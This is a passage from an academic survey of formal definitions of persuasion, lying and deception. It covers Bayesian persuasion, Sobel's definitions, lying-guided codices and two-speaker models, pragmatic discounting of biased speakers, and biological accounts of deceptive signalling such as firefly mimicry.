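The first row follows from a general result in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. A sender who wants the same thing in every state must be indifferent between all the messages she ever sends. At least one of the prosecutor's messages has to leave the judge's probability of guilt at 0.3 or lower. The judge acquits after that message, so none of the prosecutor's other messages can lead to a conviction. In the second row, the judge takes the prosecutor's silence as a sign of innocence.

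Whether the prosecutor persuades the judge depends on the definition. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as "influencing behavior via provision of information", which the prosecutor clearly does. But under the 2021 definition of Bonnet and colleagues, he does not persuade the judge that anyone is guilty. When he chooses the test, he doesn't know whether it will flag the defendant, and even if it does, she only comes to think that guilt is as likely as innocence.

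His reports are also truthful. When he tells the judge that the test flagged the defendant, he believes it and wants her to believe it, so he is intentionally sincere in BIC. He isn't hiding anything either, since she knows as much about the case as he does.

Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge is harder to say. If manipulation means influencing people other than by giving them good reasons, he does not, because a flag is a reason to think guilt more likely. But he picked the test so that the reasons she received would lead to convictions, and a perfect test would have made her right every time. She seems to have a fair complaint about his choice of test, though not about anything he told her.

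Kamenica and Gentzkow ask whether persuasion can work when the receiver knows that the sender chose the information "with the intent of manipulating her action". In the model, this intent appears only in the prosecutor's payoffs. Suppose a second prosecutor wants only correct verdicts, and her laboratory offers only this one test. She would report the same result in the same words, and the judge should draw the same conclusion.

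### Sobel's definitions of lying and deception

Economists often use "lie" and "deceive" informally when discussing such games. Sobel gives both words exact definitions. To define lying, he assumes that the players share a language before the game begins. For every set of states Θ₀, it has a message that means "the state θ is in Θ₀". Such a message is:

- a **lie** if θ is not in Θ₀;
- **true** if θ is in Θ₀;
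- the **whole truth** if θ is the only state in Θ₀.

The sender in the basic model knows the state, so she cannot be honestly mistaken. For senders with imperfect information, Sobel suggests treating messages as statements about what they have observed. The guide would then not be lying, as long as her directions match what she observed.

He writes that intentions "do not play a role in my definition". His definition is close to BIC's definition of lying without the intention clause, and he accepts that jokes and ironic remarks can therefore be lies. Unlike the 2021 logic, it also has a separate category for truthful telling, with two grades. One is telling the whole truth, as the nurse does about the diagnosis, and the other is saying something true that is not the whole truth, as the seller does about the car.

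Deception depends on what the receiver believes. Let μ(θ | m) be the probability he gives to state θ after message m. Then m is deceptive in state θ if the sender could have sent some other message n, with μ(θ | n) > 0, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

where p is at least 0 but less than 1, and ρ is a probability distribution that gives the true state no chance at all. In other words, the belief produced by m is a mixture of the belief that n would have produced and one that is completely wrong. For example, suppose a patient has flu. One thing the doctor could say would leave him 60 per cent sure that it is flu and 40 per cent sure that it is a cold. Instead she says something that leaves him at 30 per cent for flu, 20 per cent for a cold and 50 per cent for an allergy. This is an equal mixture of the first belief and certainty that he has an allergy, so what she said is deceptive.

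Sobel also defines *strong* deception, where n would have moved the receiver straight towards the truth:

μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I(· | θ)

Here I(· | θ) represents certainty about the true state, and the beliefs after m and n must differ. With only two states, the two kinds of deception are the same.

Under these definitions, a person can lie without deceiving anyone. For example, referees often overstate a candidate's abilities in letters of recommendation, but readers who know by how much still form accurate beliefs. In some models of costly lying, every sender exaggerates by a predictable amount and the receiver works out the truth. But if a few receivers take the messages literally, the same exaggerations deceive them.

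Military feints are a form of deception without lying. Sobel discusses a model by Hendricks and McAfee in which an attacker moves resources towards one of two fronts, hoping that the defender will reinforce the wrong one. Troop movements have no agreed meaning in the model, so they cannot be lies. In an earlier model by Sobel, a sender whose interests are opposed to the receiver's tells the truth to win the receiver's trust and exploit it later. The receiver forms a false belief about the sender, even though what he was told about the world is true.

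A message can also be both a lie and deceptive, even in equilibrium. Suppose states 0 and 1 are equally likely, message A means "the state is 0" and message B means "the state is 1". The sender always says B in state 1, and in state 0 she says it half the time. The state is therefore 1 in two out of every three cases in which the receiver hears B, so he is right to give state 1 a probability of 2/3. Yet when the state is 0, B is a lie, and it is deceptive because A would have revealed the truth.

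Some economists would not call this deception. Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who think of deception as producing and exploiting false beliefs, which they consider incompatible with ordinary equilibrium. They count a belief as false only if it conflicts with what the receiver could have inferred from the sender's strategy. Sobel's broader notion seems more useful here, because people who know that one statement in three is false can still be misled by the false one.

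Sobel describes deception informally as "a deliberate attempt by the Sender to induce incorrect beliefs", but nothing in his formula corresponds to "deliberate". Bonnet and colleagues' definition of persuasion has a similar gap. Sobel's formula does depend on how the sender expects the receiver to interpret each message, so it is closer to a condition on what the sender knows than on what the sender intends. By this definition, the teacher deceives her pupil because she knows that mentioning parasitic plants would have given him a more accurate belief.

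Sobel's definition also covers silence, which he allows to count as a message. Silence that leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged is deceptive whenever the sender could have said something to bring the receiver closer to the truth. Under this definition, the woman who passes a stranger without mentioning her shoe size deceives him, just as she would be withholding information in BIC without its intention clause.

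Sobel's separate definition of *damage* can exclude such cases. A message is damaging if a different one would have led the receiver to act more in his own interest. The stranger has no use for the shoe size, so the message does not damage him. The US Federal Trade Commission's definition of deception similarly requires a material effect on the consumer. But damage depends on the receiver's interests, not on what the sender was trying to do. The teacher would damage her pupil if his mistake lost him a mark in an exam. The manager damages the shareholders by truthfully saying "high" when m is 0.35, although she neither lies nor deceives them.

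### Do payoffs make intent unnecessary?

An economist might argue that we don't need a concept of intent once we know the payoffs. If we also know which messages are available and how the receiver will react to them, we can work out which messages it makes sense for the sender to send. Adding that she *intends* the result doesn't change these predictions.

The nurse and the rival are also easy to describe with payoffs. The nurse's payoff is higher if the patient recovers, and the rival's is higher if the patient suffers.

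But a payoff function describes what the sender wants, and it may not show whether a false belief was a means to it or a by-product. Sometimes it does. In the game in *When Less is More* (2025), a sender sees the result of a coin toss and gains only if the receiver guesses wrong. She has no way of winning that doesn't involve his being mistaken. (A variant of the game can describe a harmless butterfly that resembles a poisonous one, so payoffs of this kind do not even require a mind.)

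The car seller's payoff is less informative. Suppose he gets 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, and he knows that his remark will give the buyer two beliefs. The buyer will correctly believe that the car has not broken down under this owner, and wrongly believe that the seller has owned it for years. Either belief alone would lead the buyer to buy the car. One seller might be counting on the true belief and another on the false one. Their payoffs, knowledge and words, and the buyer's response, are all the same, so the game represents both sellers the same way.

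Sobel's definition of a *bluff* comes closer to capturing intent. A sender engages in a *charade* if another choice would have been strictly better for her had the receiver already known the state. A bluff is a charade that is also deceptive. The teacher is not bluffing, because she would have given the same lesson even if her pupil had already known about the exceptions. A seller who pays to advertise that his car has never broken down for him, hoping that buyers will assume he has owned it for years, is bluffing, because he would not have paid for the advertisement if they had already known the truth about the car.

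This separates the two cases well, but it fails when talk is free. Sobel proved that charades never occur in cheap-talk games, because if the receiver already knows the state, all messages have the same effect and no other message would have been strictly better. A seller who makes the same remark in conversation therefore isn't bluffing. He would be if speaking cost him a penny, although his motives would hardly have changed. A charade also doesn't have to mislead anyone. A worker who takes a useless degree only to prove her ability is performing a charade, but employers learn the truth about her ability from it.

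Equilibria in which the sender randomises cause another difficulty. The sender who says B half the time in state 0 must get the same payoff from A, or she would always choose the better message. A poker player who bluffs with a weak hand as often as the equilibrium requires is likewise indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing. Her payoffs help to explain how often people bluff in such a game, but they give her no reason to bluff in this particular hand. If we defined intentional deception as deception that has a higher payoff than honesty, her bluff would not count as intentional.

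### Penalties without intent

This may not matter for some purposes. Someone designing penalties for misleading reports could base them on what people say, or on the beliefs they produce, without asking what those people intended. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) compare the two approaches in a model that builds on Sobel's distinction. They use "lie" for any departure from the message the language prescribes, and note that one dictionary definition of the word requires an intent to deceive while another does not.

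The sender in their model knows s, which could be a job applicant's ability. The language does not describe ability exactly. It prescribes the report s + x, where x is random noise, much as grades and degrees reflect ability imperfectly. If she reports r and the receiver's estimate of the state is then P(r), her payoff is

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E(θ | s))²

The first term means she wants the estimate to be high. The second is the cost of lying, which grows with the distance between her report and the prescribed one. The third is the cost of deceiving, which grows with the gap between the receiver's estimate and her own, E(θ | s).

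The two costs have opposite effects. The following figures come from solving their equations for a sender who knows the state exactly, with a variance of 1 for both the state and the noise, and an average noise of zero:

| Cost of lying (c) | Cost of deceiving (e) | Average exaggeration | Receiver's remaining uncertainty (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
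| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 0.01 |

A cost of deceiving gives the sender a reason to leave the noise out of her report, so the receiver learns more. He then relies more on reports, which gives her more reason to exaggerate, but he expects the average exaggeration and can subtract it. Lowering the cost of lying increases both the exaggeration and what the receiver learns. In the third row, the reports are heavily inflated and the receiver learns almost everything. But if the cost of lying is zero, reports have no meaning fixed in advance, and the receiver learns nothing in the type of equilibrium that Bertomeu and Cheynel study.

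The sender's costs from these inflated reports grow without limit as the cost of lying approaches zero. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that an extra penalty on messages that are both untruthful and deceptive can make reports almost fully informative while keeping her costs low.

However, the cost of deceiving applies to every gap between the receiver's estimate and the sender's, whatever caused it. An applicant who lists her grades as the language prescribes still incurs the cost if they happen to make her look better than she is. This may be acceptable if the cost represents a bad working relationship with an employer who expected someone better, but it would be harder to defend if the cost represents a penalty for dishonesty.

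## How a listener uses a speaker's aims to find the truth

The prosecutor who wanted a conviction regardless of the facts could not persuade the judge to convict, even when he was free to say anything. That result assumes he can think of the best lie as easily as he can state the truth. If lies are instead hard to invent, and people invent them by altering the truth, a listener could learn something even from a speaker who always wants the same outcome.

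### Rules that show a speaker how to lie

*A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) begins with a customer outside a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess explained that only people meeting a friend already inside could get in. The customer then claimed to have a friend inside, and later admitted that without her explanation it would not have been clear which lie to tell.

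In their model, the listener announces a set of rules, called a *codex*, and promises to accept any claim that satisfies all of them. He cannot check the claim. Each rule has the form "if these facts hold, then so must that one", and no two rules may make conflicting demands on the same speaker. The speaker knows the true state, wants to be accepted whatever it is, and follows a fixed procedure:

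1. If the truth satisfies the codex, tell the truth.
2. If not, find a rule that the truth breaks, change the fact in its "then" part, and claim the result if it satisfies the codex. Otherwise go back to the truth and try another broken rule.
3. If nothing works, tell the truth.

The *guidance relation* makes the second step precise. A codex L guides the speaker from state s to state t, written s →_L t, if for every fact on which s and t differ, L has a rule whose "if" part is true in both states and whose "then" part is true in t.

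For example, a hiring committee wants candidates whose preferences are consistent. It asks each of them to compare three plans, a, b and c, two at a time, and announces four rules:

- If you prefer a to b and b to c, you must prefer a to c.
- If you prefer b to a and c to b, you must prefer c to a.
- If you prefer a to b and a to c, you must prefer c to b.
- If you prefer c to a and c to b, you must prefer a to b.

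Only the four rankings that do not put b in the middle satisfy all the rules. Alice, Bob and Carol are all willing to lie. Alice ranks the plans a, c, b, so she passes by telling the truth. Bob ranks them a, b, c, which breaks the third rule. He can fix this by swapping b and c, so he lies by claiming Alice's ranking and passes. Carol prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and this circle breaks the first rule. Correcting it as the rule requires gives her Bob's true ranking, which also fails.

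Two sets describe what a codex achieves:

T(L) = the states that satisfy every rule in L

P(L) = the states from which L guides the speaker to some state in T(L)

If the listener wants to accept exactly the speakers whose true state is in a set A, he needs a codex with P(L) = A. He achieves this *truthfully* if T(L) = A too, meaning nobody he accepts needed to lie. Under its codex, the committee accepts everyone with consistent preferences and nobody else, but some of them, like Bob, have to lie to be accepted.

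The wording of a codex matters as well as which claims satisfy it. Suppose an employer wants people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, to three scenarios. If he announces that the second and third answers must match the first, anyone can work out how to pass. He could instead announce that whenever an applicant's answers to two successive scenarios differ, the answer to the remaining one must match the later of the two, with the first scenario counted as following the third. Answering all yes or all no is still the only way to pass, but now only the people he wants get through. Someone whose true answers are yes, no, no is guided to yes, yes, no, which also fails. Someone whose true answers are yes, yes, no is guided to no, yes, no, which fails too. The six failing sets of answers lead from one to the next in a loop, which Glazer and Rubinstein call a "circle of lies".

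Some aims are impossible to achieve. For example, no codex picks out exactly the people for whom just one of three statements is true. If all of these people could pass by telling the truth, someone for whom none of the statements is true could pass too, because any rule that this person broke would supply a single "yes" to claim. The problem remains if some of the people with one true statement pass by lying instead.

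Glazer and Rubinstein tested the procedure online on people who had taken a course in game theory. Participants said when they went to bed, which of two cakes they preferred and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then answered the same questions again under six rules, imagining that they very much wanted to enter a lottery and that nobody could check their answers. Of those whose first answers already satisfied the rules, 80 per cent gave acceptable answers, compared with 54 per cent of those whom the rules guided to an acceptable lie and 36 per cent of everyone else. Of the guided participants who gave acceptable answers, 68 per cent told the lie that the rules guided them to.

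So the truth does affect which lies people find. But the procedure describes people only roughly, and a listener who relied on it here would have accepted more than a third of those he meant to reject.

### Two speakers and one-way cheating

A second speaker with the opposite aim can help the listener find the truth. *Magical Implementation* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2024) describes two invigilators who saw one student whisper to another during an exam. Neither invigilator has seen the exam, which includes the question "Solve α + 1 = 4". The invigilator who dislikes the whisperer says that the whisper was "α = 3". The one who likes him says that it was only advice to solve α + 1 = 4 first. We should believe the friendly invigilator. If the whisper was only advice, the hostile invigilator could have solved the equation and invented her version. If the whisper was "α = 3", the friendly invigilator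 would have had to guess which of the many equations with that solution was on the exam.

The same reasoning can work when the listener designs the rules himself. Suppose a rector is deciding whether to appoint Professor G to a chair. Two colleagues, Plus and Minus, both know whether G is a genuine scholar of economics, of law and of psychology. We write the answers as three digits, so 110 means economics and law but not psychology. The rector wants to appoint G only if exactly one answer is yes, which is the condition that no codex can pick out with a single speaker. Plus wants G appointed and Minus doesn't, whatever the facts.

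The rector gives each professor a codex that accurately describes the states in which that professor should get his way. Only 100, 010 and 001 satisfy Plus's rules, and only the other five states satisfy Minus's. The procedure for lying differs slightly from the 2012 one. A speaker whose altered state fails now continues from that state instead of returning to the truth.

Suppose the true state is 110. It satisfies Minus's rules, so he says 110. Plus has to look for a lie:

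1. The state 110 breaks his rule "if economics and law, then psychology", which leads him to 111.
2. That breaks "if economics and psychology, then not law", which leads him to 101.
3. That breaks "if economics and not law, then not psychology", which leads him to 100. This satisfies all his rules, so he says 100.

The rector has two conflicting reports, and he asks what each professor would have said if the other were right. If Minus is right and the state is 110, Plus would have said 100, as he did. If Plus is right and the state is 100, Minus would have broken his rule "if neither law nor psychology, then not economics" and said 000. The rector believes Minus because he said 110, which he would not have said if the state were 100.

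The rector can do this for every state:

| True state | Plus says | Minus says |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 011 |
| 010 | 010 | 110 |
| 011 | 010 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 | 000 |
| 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 110 | 100 | 110 |
| 111 | 100 | 111 |

Each pair of reports can come from only one true state, so the rector can always work out the facts and who is lying. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* that, when every state favours at least one of the two speakers, cheating runs only one way if and only if no two true states can lead to the same pair of reports.

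The method fails if a professor understands how it works. When the state is 110, Plus can say 010 instead of 100. The rector will find in the table that 010 and 110 are what he would hear if 010 were true, and conclude that Minus is the liar. Plus can win this way in three of the five states where he should lose, and Minus can in all three of his. Glazer and Rubinstein accept that a professor might gain by outsmarting the rector, but they assume that each professor treats his codex as a puzzle and doesn't consider what the other will say.

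### When the truth serves the aim

Conradie and colleagues generalise these models by dropping the codex. They start from the set of states that the speaker wants the listener to believe in, called the *winning set* W. The speaker's intent appears in the model only as this set. They then write R[s] for the states the speaker might claim when the true state is s, and require three things:

- **R1:** R[s] is never empty, so the speaker always has something to claim.
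- **R2:** If s is in W, then R[s] = {s}. When the truth serves her aim, she tells it.
- **R3:** If s is not in W, then either everything in R[s] is in W or R[s] = {s}. When the truth does not serve her aim, she tells a lie that does, or she tells the truth.

For example, Alice reports her true ranking because it is in the winning set. Bob's true ranking is not in the set, so he claims one that is. Carol tells the truth because she can't find a lie that works.

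A listener who knows R and hears a claim t concludes that the true state is one of those that could have led to t. The historian Baruch Halpern reads the annals of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser in this way. The king's scribes exaggerated but could not make up whole campaigns, so Halpern asks what the least is that the king could have done to support each boast. A king who claimed "I conquered Egypt", for example, might only have raided a border post.

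In these models a lie is a claim that differs from the true state, whatever the speaker's aim. But truthful telling mostly happens when the aim and the facts agree. This makes it a different kind of special case from the one found earlier by sorting speech by the speaker's belief. Alice believes what she says, but she says it because it gets her the job, and she would have lied if she had had Bob's ranking.

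Suppose the patient's illness might be serious or mild, and the rival wants him to believe that it is serious. It is serious, and both the rival and the nurse tell him so. The rival would have said "serious" in either case, so a patient who understands this learns nothing from him. The nurse would have said "mild" if the illness were mild, so the patient can learn the diagnosis from her. Neither has lied, but the patient still needs to know the rival's aim to see how little evidence the rival's statement provides.

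Strictly, the listener needs to know R, and the aim is only part of it. A speaker who always tells the truth satisfies all three conditions whatever she wants him to believe, because R3 allows her to report losing states honestly. If he knows that she always tells the truth, he can ignore her aim. R3 also doesn't distinguish a speaker who refuses to lie from one who, like Carol, would lie if she could. This doesn't matter for interpreting a claim, but a theory of honesty would have to separate them.

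The models assume that speakers always know the true state, so they don't cover a guide who sends a traveller the wrong way in good faith. If the traveller considered only what the guide wanted him to believe, he would find no reason to doubt her and would still go the wrong way.

### Five levels of strategy

A speaker or listener is *strategic* in this framework if she takes the other's reasoning into account. A naive speaker follows R, and a naive listener believes what he hears. Conradie and colleagues consider five combinations.

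Suppose a king wants his readers to believe that he conquered a land or received tribute from it. His scribes habitually report conquests and tribute truthfully, report raids as conquests, and admit when there was no campaign, but they can abandon this habit if they are strategic.

| Case | Scribes | Reader | Report after a raid | Report after no campaign | What the reader concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
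| 0 | Naive | Naive | Conquest | No campaign | The report is true |
| 1 | Strategic | Naive | Conquest or tribute | Conquest or tribute | The report is true |
| 2 | Naive | Strategic | Conquest | No campaign | "Conquest" means a conquest or a raid |
| 3 | Strategic | Strategic, but thinks the scribes are naive | Tribute | Tribute | There was tribute |
| 4 | Strategic | Strategic, and knows that the scribes are too | Tribute | Tribute | Nothing |

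Knowing the king's aim helps in case 2, where the reader's conclusion always includes the truth, but it misleads him in case 3. There he discounts reports of conquest because naive scribes exaggerate raids, and he trusts reports of tribute because naive scribes never invent them. The scribes know this, so they report tribute. In case 4 he realises that they would write the same thing whatever happened, which puts him in the same position as the judge listening to the prosecutor.

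These results depend on why the scribes normally stay close to the truth. If they merely lack imagination, a cleverer scribe can escape the limit. If they fear readers who would know there had been no campaign, cleverness won't help them, and a strategic reader can keep using R. This second reason is the main basis for Halpern's principle, but in the analysis of cases 1, 3 and 4 the scribes can ignore R altogether.

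### When the listener has to work out the aim

Conradie and colleagues also consider a speaker who hides what he wants, so that the listener has to infer it from a series of episodes. The listener separates the claims he can verify from those he can't, and uses them to estimate the speaker's winning set. He also draws general conclusions about the speaker from background knowledge. Sometimes a new episode contradicts these conclusions and also includes a claim that seems to go against the speaker's aim. An ordinary listener then believes everything in that episode, because he assumes nobody would say such things unless they had to. A strategic listener, suspecting that the speaker staged the surprise, believes the opposite of whatever he can't verify.

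One of their two case studies concerns a small textile trader in Amsterdam around 1950. A director of his bank, whom he had never met, invited him to a lavish lunch and asked his opinion of the city's economy. Over dessert the director mentioned that a firm that was one of the trader's important customers was doing very well. The trader said he was going to wash his hands, ran to a telephone booth and told his office to stop all deliveries to the firm and reclaim what it could. Two weeks later the firm went bankrupt. The bank was the firm's main creditor and had first claim on any goods the firm held.

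In the formal version, the trader's earlier dealings suggest that the bank is well informed and solves its clients' problems. He infers that clients need the bank more than it needs any one of them, and that the bank wants to appear knowledgeable. At lunch, the director asks questions as if the bank needed *him* and did not know much about the economy, so both inferences now seem wrong. An ordinary trader would conclude that the bank had dropped its usual pose and was being frank, so the firm must be sound. The real trader instead asks why a bank would go to so much trouble to reassure him and, by the strategic rule, concludes that the bank is well informed after all and that the firm is in difficulty.

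He was right, but the rule goes further than suspicion alone justifies. If the director would have praised the firm whatever its condition, his praise is no evidence either way. To conclude that the firm is failing, the trader must also assume that the bank would not spend so much effort on a sound one. This is plausible here, since a sound firm hardly needs the confidence of one small supplier. But the rule reverses every unverifiable claim in such an episode without checking whether a similar assumption holds. A director who expected the trader to use the rule could ruin a healthy firm by praising it to him. Conradie and colleagues suggest that a more refined rule might treat different claims differently.

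### Discounting by degrees

A listener does not have to choose between accepting a claim and reversing it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, describe a listener who adjusts his probabilities according to what the speaker wants. The speaker scores each possible statement u as follows:

U(u) = ln P(w | u) + β ln P(w* | u)

Here w is the true state, w* is the state the speaker wants the listener to believe, and P is the probability that someone who took the statement at face value would give to each. She is more likely to choose statements with higher scores. If β is zero, she only wants to inform. The larger β is, the more her aim affects what she says. The listener infers the true state from her statement, using her presumed aim and the rules of probability.

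This explains how weak evidence can backfire. If a prosecutor who badly wants a conviction produces only one unimpressive witness, the jury may conclude that he has nothing better and become less inclined to convict. The buyer who assumed the worst about anything the salesman left out reasoned similarly.

Barnett and colleagues tested this on 723 people with a game about five hidden sticks. One contestant wanted the judge to think that the sticks were longer than five inches on average, and the other wanted the judge to think they were shorter. Each could show the judge one stick. Participants first said which sticks they expected the contestants to show, and then acted as judges. About two thirds expected each contestant to show the strongest evidence for his side. When a contestant showed these people a stick that only slightly favoured his side, their average judgement moved against him,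 to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants' average judgement was 50.1.

Everyone knew what the contestants wanted, so the difference came from how people expected them to pursue it. But the researchers measured these expectations instead of assigning them, so people who expected the strongest evidence may have differed from the rest in other ways. The contestants also could not lie, because they had to show a real stick.

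People seem to be better at allowing for a speaker's aim than at allowing for a speaker who anticipates this. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a study by Oktar and colleagues in which a model where people allow for the adviser's aim best captured how they weigh advice. It also cites Fang and colleagues, who found that listeners do not guard against speakers who exploit this kind of reasoning. These listeners are like the reader in case 3, who knows what the king wants but underestimates his scribes.

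## Deception defined by its function

The *Photuris* firefly does not intend to deceive the males she eats, so every definition that requires intention excludes her. The 2021 logic of persuasion also excludes her, because she does not know what her flash will make a male believe. A definition that counts her flash as deception, as biologists do, needs another way to distinguish it from the guide's honest mistake. The main candidates are the benefit she gets from misleading the male and the history that explains why she flashes.

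### Moving probabilities the wrong way

Brian Skyrms gave an influential definition based on benefit in his book *Signals* (2010). He wanted a theory that applied even to bacteria, which exchange signals but have no beliefs, so he looked at how a signal changes the probabilities of different states of the world from the receiver's standpoint. In a passage quoted in Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Skyrms says that a signal carries *misinformation* if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other. The signal is *deceptive* if senders use such misinformation systematically and it leaves them better off, and the receiver worse off, than if the receiver had known the actual state.

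To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that a male *Photinus* flies over a patch of grass that holds a mate with probability 0.2, a predator with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.7. Mates always answer his flash, and predators answer half the time. He therefore gets an answer with probability 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. After an answer, the probability of a mate is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the probability of a predator is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

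If the answering flash came from a predator, it carries misinformation, because it has raised the probability of a mate from 0.2 to 0.8 when there is no mate. The flash is deceptive because this misinformation leads to the male's death and gives the predator a meal she would have missed if he had known what she was.

A real mate's flash also carries misinformation, because it raises the probability of a predator from 0.1 to 0.2. But it isn't deceptive, because the male loses nothing by responding. In this example, only the clauses about benefit and expense separate honest females from predators.

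### More accurate and still eaten

The predator's flash has also done something that we would not expect of a deceptive signal. The actual state is "predator", and the male now gives it twice the probability he gave it before. Fallis and Lewis argue that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, and they propose to measure this with scoring rules, which statisticians developed for grading forecasts. One of them, the Brier rule, takes the gap between each state's probability and the truth (1 for the actual state and 0 for the others), squares the gaps and adds them up. A higher total means a larger error:

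Before the flash: 0.2² + 0.9² + 0.7² = 1.34

After the flash: 0.8² + 0.8² + 0² = 1.28

The male has become far too confident that he has found a mate, but he has also stopped thinking that the grass is probably empty, and the second change improves his accuracy slightly more than the first reduces it. The logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability he gives to the actual state, also shows an improvement. The flash does not mislead him by either measure, so it cannot deceive him.

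Fallis and Lewis support their approach with a shell game. A performer hides a ball under one of three cups. A player lifts one cup and finds nothing, so her probabilities for the other two rise from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is empty, so on Skyrms's definition she has received misinformation. But she has only ruled out a wrong answer, which cannot have taken her further from the truth.

They accept that this makes the female *Photuris* firefly sneaky but not deceptive once males have adapted to her mimicry. They assume that her flash leaves the ratio of mates to predators unchanged and so only rules out empty grass, just as the player ruled out a cup. In the example above, the ratio rises from 2:1 to 4:1, which makes the flash look more like deception, but it still does not count as deceptive under the scoring rules. It is not deceptive under Sobel's definition either, because the predator's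 only alternative, silence, would have left the male even less wary of her.

Mates always answer, so a male firefly who gets no answer concludes that the grass is almost certainly empty. If a silent predator is there, the probability he assigns to her presence has dropped to 0.07 and his Brier error has risen to 1.74. By this measure her silence misleads him and her flash does not, even though the silence saves his life. Scoring rules don't measure what the receiver stands to lose from each mistake. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, suggests that a distorted picture of the stakes may matter more to a receiver than distorted probabilities, and the firefly is a good example.

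### When males expect the mimicry

According to Fallis and Lewis, the imitation *was* misleading when it first appeared. We can see why by changing how often predators answer in the example:

| Predators that answer | Probability of a mate after a flash | Probability of a predator after a flash | Brier error if it is a predator (1.34 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.81 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.47 |
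| 1 in 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

As more predators use the trick, each counts as less of a deceiver, although a male who flies down to one still dies. In the second row, the error has grown by the Brier rule but shrunk by the logarithmic rule because the predator's probability has risen above 0.1. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, objects that philosophers have not agreed on the right rule and that biologists could hardly apply one in the field. He also thinks a definition of biological deception should cover an example that biologists treat as central.

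Two other proposals make deception depend on what is normal. Peter Godfrey-Smith counts a use of a signal as deceptive if it would undermine the communication system by becoming more common. Gregory McWhirter requires the sender to use the signal differently from the average sender, so nobody deceives if everyone misuses it in the same way. Fallis and Lewis reject both. Against McWhirter, they point out that a sender can depart from the average by using a signal more precisely than others do, which helps the receiver.

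They also show that deception can survive when the receiver knows exactly how often senders misuse a signal. They adapt a game of Skyrms's, in which a male meets a female who is equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. She sends a signal and he chooses where they mate. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is his:

| Female | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
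| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females each name their own type 7/9 of the time and the other type 2/9 of the time, while aquatic females are always honest. A male who hears "terrestrial" assigns probability 7/9 to terrestrial and 2/9 to amphibious, and his best choice is the beach. If the female is in fact amphibious, the probability he gives to the truth has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9, and Fallis and Lewis show that accuracy falls on every standard measure. She gets her highest possible payoff, and neither player could do better by changing strategy. So on their account, the male's expectations alone don't clear the firefly of deception. She is cleared because her flash rules out the many cases in which the grass is empty.

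Fallis and Lewis still require the sender to benefit, because the benefit explains why the misleading is not accidental, but they reject Skyrms's way of measuring it. In another of their games, an amphibious female who poses as terrestrial benefits by Skyrms's standard, because she gets 4 and would have got 0 if the male had known her type. But she could have got 12 by sending an uninformative signal, so her pretence looks like a blunder that natural selection would remove. Fallis and Lewis prefer to ask whether the signal is part of an equilibrium, or whether selection is making it more common. They drop the requirement that the receiver be harmed, because harm to the receiver doesn't explain why anyone sends the signal, and requiring it would exclude white lies.

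### A fair arrangement with deceptive signals

Martínez uses the same mating game to question the language of manipulation that often accompanies these definitions. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly managing a channel that turns states of the world into actions, and looks for arrangements that serve them both. The best arrangement for females gives them an average payoff of 10 and males 8.67, while the best one for males gives them 10 and females 4.67. An arrangement halfway between the two gives females 7.33 and males 9.33.

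One way to reach the halfway point uses three signals, labelled "land", "water" and "beach", and the male always goes where the signal directs him. Terrestrial females say "beach" 70 per cent of the time and "land" otherwise. Amphibious females say "beach" 30 per cent of the time and "water" otherwise. Aquatic females always say "water".

When an amphibious female says "beach", the probability that she is amphibious falls from 0.33 to 0.30. Her payoff is 10 instead of 2, and the male's is 8 instead of 10. Her signal is therefore deceptive on Skyrms's definition and misleading by the measures Fallis and Lewis discuss. But a designer trying to be fair to both sides might have chosen this arrangement. Martínez concludes that looking at one signal at a time cannot show whether a sender is exploiting a receiver, though he does not object to the word "deception" here.

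The arrangement is not an equilibrium, because an amphibious female would do better by always saying "beach", so something would have to stop her. Even so, the example shows that deceptive signals can be part of a fair practice. Friends who play poker for small stakes similarly accept each other's bluffs.

### Misleading as the reason a trait exists

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, remove the benefit condition. On their definition, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation, or of keeping a piece of information from someone, and succeeds in doing so. The function of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only pumping is their function.

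Defining deception by its function separates it from error. Capuchin monkeys have alarm calls because the calls have often warned of real predators. A monkey who gives one because he wrongly thinks a predator is nearby misinforms the others, but the call's function is still to warn. *Photuris* females imitate *Photinus* flashes because the imitation has fooled *Photinus* males in the past, so their flash functions to misinform. The definition also covers deception without signals. Passion flowers have structures that resemble butterfly eggs, and these deter *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae eat the plant.

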